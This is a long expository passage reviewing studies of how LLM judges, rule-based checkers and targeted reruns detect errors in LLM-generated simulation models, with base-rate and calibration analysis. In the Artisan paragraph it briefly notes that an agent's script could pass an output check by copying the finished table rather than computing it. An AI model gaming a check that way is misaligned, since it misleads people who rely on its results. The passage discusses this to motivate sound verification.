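### How often does a wrong simulation give the right result?

Song and colleagues studied this question with MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests in fields such as heat conduction, elasticity and flow through porous rock. The requests describe the physics in ordinary technical language. For each request, the researchers wrote or adapted a reference solution for MOOSE, an open-source program for finite-element simulation. A MOOSE model is an input file that lists the terms of the equations, the boundary conditions and the materials.

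In May 2026, three language models wrote one input file for each request, without feedback. The researchers then checked which files ran and compared those with the reference:

| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that ran (of 220) | 145 | 112 | 91 |
| At least one confirmed violation | 59 (41%) | 66 (59%) | 55 (60%) |
| Only undecided checks | 27 | 13 | 6 |
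| All checks satisfied | 59 | 33 | 30 |

A violation is a difference between the problem in the file and the one in the reference, such as a missing term or a wrong coefficient. Between 41% and 60% of the files that started without an error, whether or not they finished, had at least one violation. Among those that finished, the share was 39–56%. Of the 180 files with violations, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition.

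Newer language models did not consistently do better. In November 2026, the researchers had several of them write down the intended physics before writing the input file. Of the files that ran, 68% of GPT-6 Sol's contained violations, compared with 30% of GPT-6.1 Terra's. Both models worked with reasoning turned off, so they may do better in normal use.

To find out whether the violations affect the results, Song and colleagues selected 98 of the requests before generating any files and ran all 294 files that the first three language models wrote for them. Many runs failed, timed out or simulated a different region or period, leaving 120 results to compare with the reference. Of these, 63 had a violation, 48 satisfied every check and 9 had undecided checks. They compared each result with the reference at fixed points in space at the end of the simulation and measured the deviation relative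 to the size of the reference solution.

Of the 63 results with a violation, 56 deviated by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 that satisfied every check. The median deviation was 193% for results with a violation, which is close to what a solution with the wrong sign would produce, and 0.004% for results that satisfied every check.

These figures show how well a judge could do if it saw only outputs but had the reference solution. Such a judge could reject every result that deviates by more than some threshold, and the published counts allow two choices:

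| Reject if the deviation exceeds | Rejected, of 63 with a violation | Rejected, of 48 with every check satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56 | 6 |
| 0.0001% | 61 | 26 |

With the 1% threshold, the judge misses seven violations and raises six apparent false alarms. With the stricter threshold, it catches five more violations but rejects over half of the files that satisfied every check, because small differences in mesh and time step then count as errors. An evaluator in self-validation has neither the reference solution nor full precision, so it would probably do worse on these files.

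Two violations did not show in the results even at the stricter threshold. One was not a real error, because the file described a stretched elastic bar with an equivalent equation that the checking tool did not recognise. The other was an output-equivalent error. The language model had set the diffusivity, which controls how fast a substance spreads, through a parameter that MOOSE ignores, but the concentration was the same everywhere, so nothing spread and the diffusivity had no effect.

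Of the six large deviations without a violation, four were between 1% and 3%. The other two were about 100%, although the files contained the same equations, coefficients and boundary conditions as the reference. In both problems, the solution changes sharply within a layer about 0.3 mm thick, but the mesh elements were between 1 and 5 mm wide. Neither the generated file nor the reference resolved the layer, so their results disagreed. A deviation therefore doesn't prove that the simulation model describes the wrong problem. A judge that rated these two results as unreliable would still be right, because the meshes were too coarse.

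This is mostly encouraging for a model that judges outputs, because nearly 90% of the violations changed the results by more than 1% and only one real error had no effect. But the researchers compared whole fields in a particular set of problems, and a table of a few quantities might hide more errors.

### Reading the equations instead of the results

The tool that found the violations reads the input file, not the results. This works because a MOOSE file is close to a list of equation terms. One block adds diffusion, another adds a heat source, and a third fixes the temperature on a boundary. The tool looks up each block in a table, finds the coefficient in the material definitions, and builds a description of the problem the file represents. It then compares this description with the intended one, item by item, without running a solver or using a language model.

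Each check ends as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers must agree to one part in a million. In one case the tool reported a diffusion coefficient of 1 where the expected value was 30. If the tool can't determine a value, for example because a formula supplies it, it marks the check unresolved and doesn't accept the file.

A tool like this could fail by reacting to harmless differences or by missing real ones. Song and colleagues tested for both by changing the reference files automatically. They made 962 changes that preserve the physics, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two whose coefficients add up to the original. The tool's verdict never changed, while a direct comparison of the blocks and their values flagged 742 of these changes. They also made 1,313 changes that alter the physics, such as deleting a term or doubling a coefficient. The tool flagged 1,286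 of them as violations and accepted none. The remaining 27 were unresolved or left no equation that the tool could reconstruct.

The researchers then ran some of the altered files. All 77 files with harmless changes gave the same solution as before. Of the 80 comparable files with altered physics, 75 gave a different solution and 5 gave the same one. Of those five, one had a deleted term, one had a duplicated term, one had a different initial value, and two had a doubled coefficient.

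One request from the benchmark shows how a doubled coefficient can have no effect on the reported results. A substance diffuses through a thin membrane, and in the steady state its concentration falls in a straight line from 1 on one side to 0 on the other, whatever the diffusivity. A table of concentrations therefore can't reveal a wrong diffusivity. A column for the flow would, because the amount of substance that passes through is proportional to the diffusivity.

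The share of invisible changes, 5 in 80, is not an estimate of how often language models' mistakes are invisible. Jahangirova and colleagues found that artificial faults disappeared more often than real ones in tests of single methods, and in the comparison of the language models' own files, only one real error had no effect.

The tool also has limits that a judge of results doesn't have. It doesn't check whether the mesh is fine enough or the solver has converged, so it would accept both files with the unresolved layer. Its comparison is literal, so it counts a correct file in different units as a violation. It works only for software whose input exposes the equations term by term.

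### When the intended problem is itself a guess

The tool needs a description of the intended problem. An expert supplied it in the tests above, but in practice there is only the request. Song and colleagues therefore had language models extract a description from the request, write an input file and revise the file once. In one version, the model reviewed its own file against the request and the extracted description. In another, it received the tool's report on the differences between the file and that description. The researchers scored every revised file against the expert reference, where 1 meant the file passed every check.

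The report worked better than the self-review for GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B, but worse for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-5.4 mini's file scored lower after the report than before it in 35 cases. In 28 of them, the extracted description contained a mistake, the tool correctly reported that the file disagreed with the description, and the language model changed the file to match the description. This never happened with the self-review.

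Running the files would not have exposed the damage. For GPT-5.4, more files ran after the report (143) than after the self-review (138), but the average score was lower after the report.

To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected the extracted descriptions step by step. These are GPT-5.4's average scores:

| Share of correctable mistakes fixed | After self-review | After the tool's report |
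|---|---|---|
| none | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| one third | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| two thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| all | 0.826 | 0.864 |

With the expert's own description, the report went from harmful to helpful, while the self-review barely improved. The report then beat the self-review for all four language models tested. But reading the requests well on average was not enough to make the report helpful. Of the seven language models compared, GPT-5.4 extracted the most accurate descriptions, yet it was still among those that the report harmed most.

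An evaluator that sees only results depends on its reading of the problem statement, so it may reject a correct program if it misreads the stiffness.

Even references written by experts contain mistakes. Song and colleagues corrected the sign of 38 reaction terms in 34 of their 220 reference files. When Gerstmayr and colleagues examined the tasks that the best proprietary language models had failed, they found many errors in their own task descriptions and solutions. They estimate that the best model uncovered about as many human errors as it made itself on the rigid-body tasks.

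## Does it help to show the judge the code, a plot or a new run?

A table of displacements cannot distinguish a 2 kg mass on a 50 N/m spring from a 4 kg mass on a 100 N/m spring, but anyone who reads the code can. Other errors call for other evidence. These are four possible errors in the spring program, with the stop from the previous section added:

| Error | Table of displacements | Code | Second run |
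|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of 4 kg instead of 2 kg | shows it | shows it | not needed |
| Mass and stiffness both doubled | hides it | shows it | shows it if a fixed force of 10 N pulls on the mass |
| Stop too soft, never touched | hides it | shows it | shows it if the mass starts at 0.2 m |
| Time step of 0.01 s | off by 3 mm at 0.25 s | shows the step, not the size of the error | shows the error when someone halves the step |

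A plot contains the same kind of evidence as the table. It can show all 10,001 displacements at once, which avoids the false slow motion that resampling can create, but nobody can read values from a curve to three decimal places.

The table lists what a perfect reader could find, and language models may find less. Researchers have tested the models with each kind of evidence, but no two of the studies below use the same set of tasks, so a higher success rate in one study doesn't mean that its judge saw better evidence. The most useful comparisons come from the few studies that changed the judge's evidence and kept the tasks the same.

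### Plots instead of numbers

In AutoCred, the plot-reading system of Shrikant and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.1 first uses the description of the simulation to list the simulated system's parts, assumptions and expected behaviours, and derives weighted criteria from this list. It then plots every run in the same way, describes the plots, and uses these descriptions to score each criterion from 0 to 1. A further step checks whether the criteria, weights and scores are consistent with one another. The final score is the weighted sum of the criterion scores, averaged over all runs.

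For one simulated flock, the four criteria were alignment, cohesion, avoidance of collisions and turning rate:

0.35 · 0.96 + 0.30 · 0.94 + 0.20 · 0.93 + 0.15 · 0.95 = 0.95

The 0.96 score is supported by a note that alignment rose from near zero to about 0.9 by step 250 and then stayed there. Someone who doubts the score can check this against the plot, which they couldn't do if given only a 7 out of 10.

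In one test, Shrikant and colleagues checked AutoCred against human labels for 50 randomly chosen snapshots of simulated swarms. The labels recorded whether the agents were aligned, flocking or grouped. The published losses mean that AutoCred typically gave the correct label a probability of 78% for "aligned", 86% for "flocking" and 76% for "grouped", compared with about 50% for guessing.

In the other tests, the researchers set the truth themselves by choosing good and bad settings. They repeated each assessment seven times:

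| Simulation | Setting | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and sheep | both species survive | 93.8–95.2 |
| Wolves and sheep | wolves die out, sheep multiply | 9.1–11.0 |
| Flocking | balanced rules | 93.8–96.1 |
| Flocking | four distorted sets of rules | 9.9–31.3 |
| Asset returns | volatility changes over time | 96.1–97.5 |
| Asset returns | constant volatility | 20.6–22.3 |

The scores separate good from bad settings by a wide margin, but the bad settings destroy the behaviour that the description requires. A wrong mass is much harder to notice. The spring with a 4 kg mass still oscillates smoothly between 0.1 and −0.1 m, but its period is 1.78 s instead of 1.26 s. A judge that looks for the right shape would miss this error. AutoCred would need a numerical criterion to catch it.

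Another test, using asset returns, is closer to a subtle error. In real markets, losses tend to raise later volatility more than gains do, which economists call the leverage effect. The researchers required this effect from a simulation that cannot produce it. The score fell only to 83.8–86.9%, so a simulation without a required property would still pass at a threshold of 80%. When the description also stated that the simulation treats gains and losses alike, the score was 90.5–92.6%. Shrikant and colleagues consider the higher score correct because the requirement contradicts the stated model. The result also shows a risk for self-validation, since an evaluator may give a high score despite a missing behaviour if something in the problem statement seems to explain it.

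Plots work better when the judge also has a correct picture to compare them with. *InteractScience* (2025), a benchmark of interactive science demonstrations, gives its judge reference snapshots and a checklist. People checked 200 of the judge's decisions and found fewer than 5% wrong. In some of the mistakes, the judge treated differences in colour or line thickness as scientific errors. A judge that reads a table of numbers cannot make this mistake, but self-validation provides no reference snapshots.

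False alarms do more damage when the judge can also make changes. *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts* (2026) examines agents that look at a figure and revise the script that drew it. The revisions improved figures with structural faults but made some good figures worse through unnecessary edits. The "critic agent" that Möltner and colleagues propose for rebuilding faulty simulation models could have the same problem.

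### When the error is visible in the text

A judge without code can be very accurate if its prompt contains both the answer and the rule the answer breaks. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to imitate software tools, such as a flight-booking service, to produce training material for AI agents. The judge receives the tool's specification, a call to the tool and the imitated response, and decides whether the response is right. In one example, a call for statistics gave a start date later than the end date. The imitated tool reported success, and the judge pointed out that it should have returned an error.

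The judge was correct in 680 of 698 cases (97%), a total that combines two different tests. In 498 cases, the tool's data already contained the correct response, so a program could determine whether the response being judged was right. The judge made 15 mistakes on these, but about 98% of the responses were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have done about as well. The other 200 cases are more informative because most contained deliberate errors. The researchers checked these by hand and found that the judge had made three mistakes.

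An evaluator of simulation results can just as easily check that the mass starts at 0.100 m, because it has both numbers. Checking the displacement at 0.25 s is harder, because the problem statement doesn't give the expected value and the evaluator has to calculate it. This judge's success is therefore better evidence that it can check starting values, units and missing columns than that it can check motion.

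### Reading the code

Judges that read code were unreliable not long ago. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight language models, given a description and a function but no correct solution, could tell if the function did what the description required. Software tests determined which of the 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions were correct. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and 35% of the wrong Python functions. It also rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python functions.

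The researchers then took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. They made one version of each with a bug and another with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable. Both models rejected at least 88% of the versions with a bug. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmlessly changed Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, so part of its success came from rejecting code that looked unusual, whether or not it had a bug. The rule-based tool that Song and colleagues built for MOOSE files never changed its verdict after a harmless change.

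Current language models do much better, at least on short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six of them on correct and buggy versions of Python and Java programs from well-known collections. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones.

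Showing the judge the code can be worthwhile despite the extra false alarms, because the judge can then explain what is wrong with the code. Claude Haiku rejected a function for the greatest common divisor and explained that, for the inputs 35 and 21, the function calls itself with 14 and 21 forever. A programmer can check this by hand in a minute. The judge can also propose a fix, which an evaluator that sees only results cannot do. Among the correct rejections, the proposed fix passed the tests in 93.1% of cases.

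Some of the improvement since GPT-4-turbo may come from easier tasks and better labels. Crupi and colleagues used functions from real projects, many of which depend on code that the judge couldn't see, and they attributed 27% of the false acceptances they examined to ambiguous descriptions. Farrag used small, self-contained exercises that may have been in the models' training data. Farrag also worked hard to establish which programs were correct. With the collections' original labels, the longer prompt's false-alarm rate would have been 20.3% instead of 5.9%. Many of these apparent false alarms were real bugs that the original tests had missed.

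Code in an unfamiliar language may also be harder to judge. Farrag cites a 2026 test by Mahmud in which twelve current language models reviewed designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A judge that reads Exudyn code might also reject many correct simulations, whereas an evaluator that reads only a table doesn't need to know Exudyn.

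### Does a correct solution help more than the manual?

In *SimBench*, Wang, Negrut and colleagues (2024) varied only what a code-reading judge received. Their tasks are the closest to the Innsbruck group's. Language models write or modify programs for PyChrono, which simulates mechanisms, vehicles, robots and sensors. The benchmark has 34 systems with three tasks each, and the comparison covers 1,938 programs by 19 language models. PyChrono experts decided which programs worked.

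The judge follows a set of rules for deducting points, for example for missing parts, wrong use of the software or fragile code. It always sees the program. In addition, it receives an expert's solution, about 4,000 tokens of documentation, or both. The researchers measured how well its scores agree with the experts' verdicts by a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

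| What the judge receives besides the program | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Expert's solution and documentation | 0.69 |
| Expert's solution | 0.57 |
| Documentation | about 0.26 |

The last figure can be calculated from the published averages, though Wang and colleagues don't report it in their discussion. They observe that the judge with documentation alone behaved much like a measure of textual similarity. It ranked GPT-4o second among the 19 language models, although GPT-4o had the lowest share of working programs, two out of 102. Checking only whether a program starts gave a correlation of 0.49, which is higher than this judge's and not much lower than that of the judge with an expert's solution.

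Wang and colleagues describe these correlations as calculated over the 1,938 programs, but ranking the 19 language models by their published averages gives exactly the same values, 0.69 and 0.57. The correlations therefore show how well the judge ranks language models after averaging over 102 programs each. Averaging hides many individual mistakes, so a judge could rank language models well and still be unreliable on whether a particular simulation is right. Only about 5% of the programs worked at all, so the judge was also being tested on recognising very faulty code.

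Self-validation has no expert's solution, so the judge given only the program and the manual is the closest equivalent here to an evaluator. That judge did worst, which suggests that seeing the code doesn't guarantee a good verdict if the judge has no firm expectation of what the code should contain. However, the judge models were small and are now old, and Farrag's results suggest that current ones would do better.

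The code can still show how the program obtained its results, which a judge can't tell from the results alone. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) describes Artisan, a system in which agents write scripts that reproduce published research results. Artisan runs each script and compares the output with the expected table, and a language model separately judges whether the method is appropriate. Without the second check, a script that copied the finished table from a file would pass. Similarly, a program that printed 0.1 · cos(5t) without simulating anything would pass an evaluator that sees only the spring's displacements, but its output would be wrong if someone added a damper.

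### Formulas that return believable numbers

A spreadsheet contains both formulas and results, so it offers more evidence than either code or a table alone. In *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?* (2026), Ribes, Szende and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a workbook that calculates the cost-effectiveness of a cancer treatment in 24 sheets with about 91,000 formulas. They inserted 72 errors, one per copy of the workbook, and had Claude review each copy three times.

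Claude found 58 of the 72 errors in at least two of the three reviews, and 64 in at least one. It found nearly all errors in the logic of calculations, and did worst on wrong units and on numbers supposedly miscopied from a source. In all 14 errors that it missed in at least two reviews, the faulty cell contained a valid formula and returned a believable number. Seeing the formula didn't help, because its only fault was that it didn't match a document outside the workbook.

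This is the same kind of mistake as a mass of 4 kg in a program that should have 2 kg. Unlike Claude, which worked without the source documents, an evaluator in self-validation has the problem statement. If it could also read the code, it could find the wrong mass by comparing two numbers. With only a table of results, it has to work out the mass from the motion. To catch wrong parameters, it therefore probably helps most to show the evaluator the code along with the problem statement, provided the statement gives the value.

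The number of errors also mattered. When Ribes and colleagues put all 72 errors into one workbook, Claude found only 33 by majority. A typical review of a copy with one inserted error flagged eight cells, so a person would have to check several cells for each real error found, although some of the other flags may have pointed to consequences of the same error or to genuine weaknesses. A short table of results gives a judge less to read and fewer items to flag.

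### Reading the code first, then running it

Berman and colleagues compared judgements of the same programs made before and after running them. They collected 32 Python programs that solve equations for heat, waves and flowing fluids, and made a faulty version of each by reversing a sign, adding a false term or switching off a numerical step. All the faulty versions still ran. Changes to comments and variable names brought the total to 256 programs.

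Two versions of Google's Gemini Flash first judged each program by reading it. With no problem statement, they had to infer from the code which system it was meant to simulate. They could then take up to six actions, such as rerunning a modified program or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict. Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a high reasoning setting, was right in 93% of cases after reading and gained only 1.9 percentage points from running the code. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, was worse at judging from the code alone and gained 9.3 points from running it.

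Running a program can also reinforce an evaluator's wrong judgement. In one case, Gemini 3.7 missed a false driving force in a wave simulation, then ran a check and judged the program valid because the saved values matched the ones it expected. But those were the values the faulty program would produce, so the match didn't show that the program was correct. An evaluator can avoid this error by deriving its expected values from the problem statement.

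Comments in the code misled the weaker judge. When Berman and colleagues inserted comments from a different kind of solver, Gemini 2.5 without extended reasoning accepted only 25% of the correct programs, even after running them. Gemini 3.7 was hardly affected. This supports one argument for hiding the code, since a table of results has no comments, but the argument weakens as language models improve.

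The models sometimes rejected a faulty program for the wrong reason. The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the explanations for correctly rejected programs with the actual faults. Gemini 2.5 with extended reasoning made false claims about the code in 21% of its explanations and missed every real fault in 31%. In one flow simulation, Gemini 2.5 without extended reasoning correctly noticed that the solution broke down into invalid numbers, but blamed the calculation of the shock speed instead of a reversed sign elsewhere. Gemini 3.7 always named at least one faulty line and made false claims in only 3–5% of explanations. An expert reviewed 20 of the explanations and agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro's grading of at least 18 of them on each question.

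A wrong reason does little harm to someone who only wants to reject bad simulations, but it would mislead someone trying to repair them, who would start by rewriting the shock speed. Like Gemini 2.5 with the invalid numbers, an evaluator that reads only a table may be right that something failed and still have to guess why.

Another experiment by the same researchers gives some indication of whether code helps a judge interpret results. Language models compared code, equations, a description and a shortened table. They flagged a problem in 88% of cases when the table came from a faulty solver, but in only 63% when the code itself was faulty. They also flagged one in 47% of cases without any error, so they could barely detect faulty code. Wrong numbers were easier to notice, partly because some faults made the solution grow without limit.

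Berman and colleagues then replaced the variable and function names in the code with meaningless ones. The models identified the faulty solver's table as the odd one out 7.9 percentage points less often, although the table hadn't changed. They had apparently been using the names to work out what the numbers were supposed to represent. In self-validation, the problem statement and clear column headings can provide some of that information, and they may matter more than an extra decimal place.

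Some judges receive the results of tests that someone else ran. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which six language models judged software fixes. When given official test results instead of unchecked evidence, five of the models rejected fewer good fixes, and two judged every case correctly. In another study that Farrag cites, telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference. It probably matters whether the judge can see what the tests covered.

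### New runs aimed at the question

The loan simulator from the previous section shows why even a perfect match with known results may not be enough. A language model wrote it from a description of the process and records in which every applicant spent exactly one day on a form. The program read how long each applicant had taken but ignored the value and used the standard one day. It reproduced every recorded outcome in all four runs, so the platform's own check gave it a perfect score. When an applicant's time on the form was changed to one second, the simulator predicted a finish that was a full day too late. Its predictions for other applicants waiting for the same workers were also wrong.

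Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built Vouch to decide whether to trust a single answer from such a program, rather than the program as a whole. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a precise change, such as "one technician is unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00 in run 11". Ordinary code checks that the run, the group of workers and the times exist.
2. The program runs on the original records and must reproduce them exactly.
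3. Vouch runs the program again with changed inputs and checks metamorphic relations. If another applicant needs an hour longer, that applicant's results must change, and nothing may change before the extra hour begins. If a worker is unavailable, that worker must not start a task.
4. Vouch records each failed test and refuses later answers from the same program that depend on the same kind of change.

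The tests never check the answer itself. The loan simulator fails at the third step because its output stays the same when another applicant takes an hour longer.

The researchers tested Vouch on 86 programs that five language models had written for loan applications, pharmacies, manufacturing and computer operations. Separate reference simulators supplied the correct answers, and the researchers had checked these with independent implementations. Combining programs and questions gave 9,792 cases, of which 7,056 involved programs by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These are the results for the Claude programs:

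| Check | Share of cases answered | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| Program reproduces history exactly | 85.1% | 207 |
| The same, plus changes to randomly chosen kinds of input | 84.9% | 205 |
| Answer agrees with one that a language model worked out from the rules | 66.7% | 33 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Running the program again hardly helped, as the third row shows. It helped to change the right input and know what result had to follow. Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 came from questions about the probability of taking each route through the process. These probabilities never varied in the records, so a program could ignore them without anyone noticing. In one case, all six Claude programs from one platform gave 47,253 seconds, the recorded time, for when a loan application would end. The correct answer was 207,014. Vouch refused the answer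 because the records of another application had not changed, although the new probabilities should have sent it down a different route.

The gain came from one of the three platforms, where 202 wrong answers passed the history check and Vouch accepted none of them. On another platform, the history check alone left five wrong answers, and so did Vouch. On the third, the programs written by a coding agent made no errors. Vouch also refused 430 of 6,075 correct answers. It used about one and a half extra runs per question, which takes little compute for a loan process but could take a lot for a large finite-element simulation.

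### Judges that could have run the program

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also had language models judge the same answers, which makes theirs the most direct comparison between reading and testing. Any judge can reduce its errors by refusing more answers, so they compared the judges at equal coverage. They ranked each judge's answers by its stated confidence and counted the errors among the top ones, taking as many as Vouch had accepted. The results for three judges built on Claude Haiku 5.5 were:

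| What the judge received | Cases | Wrong answers accepted by judge | By Vouch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, records, code, question and answer | 2,028 | 20 | 3 |
| Rules, records and code, for a verdict on the whole program | 6,352 | 196 | 5 |
| Rules, records, code, question and answer, with the option to run the program | 679 | 8 | 0 |

The verdict on whole programs was by far the worst, which fits the loan simulator, because a program can be right for most questions and wrong for one kind. A single score for a simulation model has the same weakness if people later use the model for several purposes.

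The comparison in the first row is somewhat unfair to the judge, because the researchers had to include answers it had rejected to match Vouch's coverage. Left to its own verdicts, the judge accepted 85.7% of the cases, and 10 wrong answers instead of 20. That is still more than Vouch's three, but the error rate is small for a judge that didn't run anything.

The option to run the program helped less than one might expect, mainly because the judges often didn't use it. Claude Haiku ran the program in only 41.8% of its cases and decided the rest by reading. Claude Sonnet ran it in 11 of 50. Nobody had told either model how to test. Vouch, by contrast, always runs its tests, which people wrote in advance for each kind of change.

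Stronger judges may not need this help. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the code and the answer, accepted 94.1% of answers in a sample of 101 cases, compared with 84.2% for Vouch, and none of the answers Sonnet accepted were wrong. At equal coverage, the two tied. But the samples for Sonnet and the open-weight judges contained at most four wrong answers, too few to tell which method is safer.

Vouch failed when the rules changed. The researchers added one worker to a group and asked the old programs about the new situation. Without further checks, the programs answered 93.9% of the questions, and 47.1% of these answers were wrong. None of the programs could reproduce the new records, so Vouch refused every answer, including the correct ones. Another check compared each answer with one that a language model had worked out from the new rules. It kept answers to 47.4% of the questions, and none of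 them were wrong. The independent calculation from the text was the better check here, and an evaluator also calculates from the text when it predicts a displacement from the problem statement.

Targeted runs would also be useful for mechanical simulations, but they would reveal different errors. If a generator defines a stop but doesn't connect it, changing the stop's stiffness in a run that reaches it will leave the motion unchanged, which reveals the error. A program that uses a mass of 4 kg instead of 2 kg passes this kind of test, because it responds to a change of mass just as a correct program would. Only a comparison with the problem statement can show that the initial value was wrong.

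## How much does one verdict prove?

How far to trust a single verdict depends on the evaluator's accuracy, but also on how many of the simulation models were wrong to begin with. Suppose an evaluator rejects 80% of wrong simulation models and accepts 90% of correct ones. It judges 1,000 simulation models from a weak generator, which gets half of them wrong, and 1,000 from a strong generator, which gets 5% wrong:

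| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong, accepted | 100 | 10 |
| Correct, accepted | 450 | 855 |
| Correct, rejected | 50 | 95 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 89% | 30% |
| Share of accepted simulation models that are correct | 82% | 98.8% |
| F-score with "wrong" as the positive class | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| F-score with "correct" as the positive class | 0.86 | 0.94 |

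A rejection is good evidence of an error with the weak generator, but with the strong one, 95 of the 135 rejections are false alarms. The strong generator writes so many correct programs that the evaluator's mistaken rejections outnumber its valid ones. Acceptances are more reliable with the strong generator, but 95% of its programs were already correct before evaluation.

For any generator, a rejection from this evaluator multiplies the odds of an error by eight, because it rejects 80% of wrong simulation models and 10% of correct ones. The odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1 for the weak generator, and from 1:19 to 8:19 for the strong one. An acceptance divides the odds of an error by 4.5, because the evaluator accepts 90% of correct models and 20% of wrong ones.

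The F-score for finding wrong simulation models halves, although the evaluator hasn't changed. F-scores like those in the Innsbruck study therefore depend on the mix of correct and wrong programs as well as on the evaluator. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the two success rates instead, which gives 85% in both columns. An evaluator that accepted everything would get 50%. The average makes studies easier to compare, but readers still need the share of wrong programs to work out how likely a rejected program is to be wrong.

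### What changes as generators improve

On the original problems, today's best generators are at least as good as the strong one in the example. Gerstmayr and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100%. Generators still fail often on the hardest tasks in the group's newer benchmark, which require them to create parts that bend, such as the tower of a wind turbine, and assemble a machine from them. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 65.4% of 240 such tasks, and GPT-5.2 in 59.6%.

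The same evaluator would give very different results on these tasks. The first row assumes that "nearly 100%" means 99%:

| Tasks and generator | Wrong | Rejections that are right | Accepted ones that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems, best generators | 1% | 7% | 99.8% |
| Rigid bodies, Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.6% | 43% | 98.0% |
| Flexible parts, Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.6% | 81% | 89.5% |
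| Rigid bodies, average of 32 open-weight models | 62.9% | 93% | 73% |

These figures are only a rough guide. The benchmark includes errors that don't show in the motion, which an evaluator that reads results would miss. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator catches 80% of the errors in every row. Better generators probably make subtler mistakes, so the real catch rate may fall along with the number of errors.

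When few programs are wrong, how much a rejection proves depends mostly on the judge's false-alarm rate. Farrag cites judges of chip designs with false-alarm rates between 2% and 59%. If 5% of the designs were faulty and a judge missed 3.5% of the faulty ones, 72% of its rejections would be right at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 8% at a rate of 59%.

Users rarely know the share of wrong programs in advance, but they can estimate it from the share that the evaluator accepts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

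share correct = (share accepted + catch rate − 1) / (catch rate + pass rate − 1)

The catch rate is the share of wrong programs that the evaluator rejects, and the pass rate is the share of correct programs that it accepts. The evaluator in the example accepts 86.5% of the strong generator's programs, so the generator's success rate is (0.865 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.95. Reporting 86.5% as the success rate would understate it by 8.5 percentage points.

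### Scores as probabilities

A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if the evaluator is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the simulation models it scores at 0.9 are correct, and likewise for other scores. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the confidence of language-model judges significantly overstates how often they are right. Calibration also doesn't carry over between generators. In the example, an accepted model has an 82% probability of being correct if it comes from one generator and 98.8% if it comes from the other.

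The cost of each error determines where to set the threshold. Suppose an expert needs one hour to review a simulation model and always finds the error if there is one. An error that nobody finds costs 30 hours of work later. A review then pays off if the probability of an error is above 1/30, or 3.3%. The total costs for 1,000 simulation models are:

| Policy | Weak generator | Strong generator |
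|---|---|---|
| Use everything without review | 15,000 h | 1,500 h |
| Expert reviews everything | 1,000 h | 1,000 h |
| Expert reviews only what the evaluator rejects | 3,450 h | 435 h |

The evaluator saves time with the strong generator, even though most of its rejections are false alarms, because a false alarm wastes only an hour. With the weak generator, 18% of the accepted programs are wrong, so the expert should review them all anyway.

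*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to set a threshold without estimating costs. The user chooses a maximum error rate, and the method uses cases with known answers to find how uncertain the judge can be and still give a verdict. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web for more information, and if that doesn't help, a person decides. The limit holds with high probability, but only if new cases resemble the known ones. It applies to the error rate across all verdicts, so with the strong generator, a judge that accepted everything would meet a 5% limit without catching any errors.

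The same evaluator can also give different verdicts on the same table. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the language-model judge of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, without changing anything. The total score moved by only about one point because the changes largely cancelled out, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Someone with one simulation model has only one verdict, so there are no other verdicts to offset a change in it.

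Averaging several calls reduces this noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise. If the noise is independent between calls, averaging five would cut noise to 14% of the variance. But averaging can't correct a consistent mistake. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges of essays repeated their scores quite precisely, but each judge was off in its own direction. Similarly, an evaluator that applies the small-swing formula to a pendulum released at 60° may reject the correct program every time.

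### When generator and evaluator misread the same sentence

Suppose a problem statement says that two springs of 50 N/m connect the 2 kg mass to the wall. The engineer means them to be joined end to end, which gives a combined stiffness of 25 N/m. The generator places them side by side, which gives 100 N/m. If the evaluator also assumes they are side by side, it calculates a displacement of −0.020 m at 0.25 s, which matches the table. The correct program would print 0.063 m, and the evaluator would reject it. More careful arithmetic wouldn't help, because the generator and evaluator both calculated correctly for springs placed side by side.

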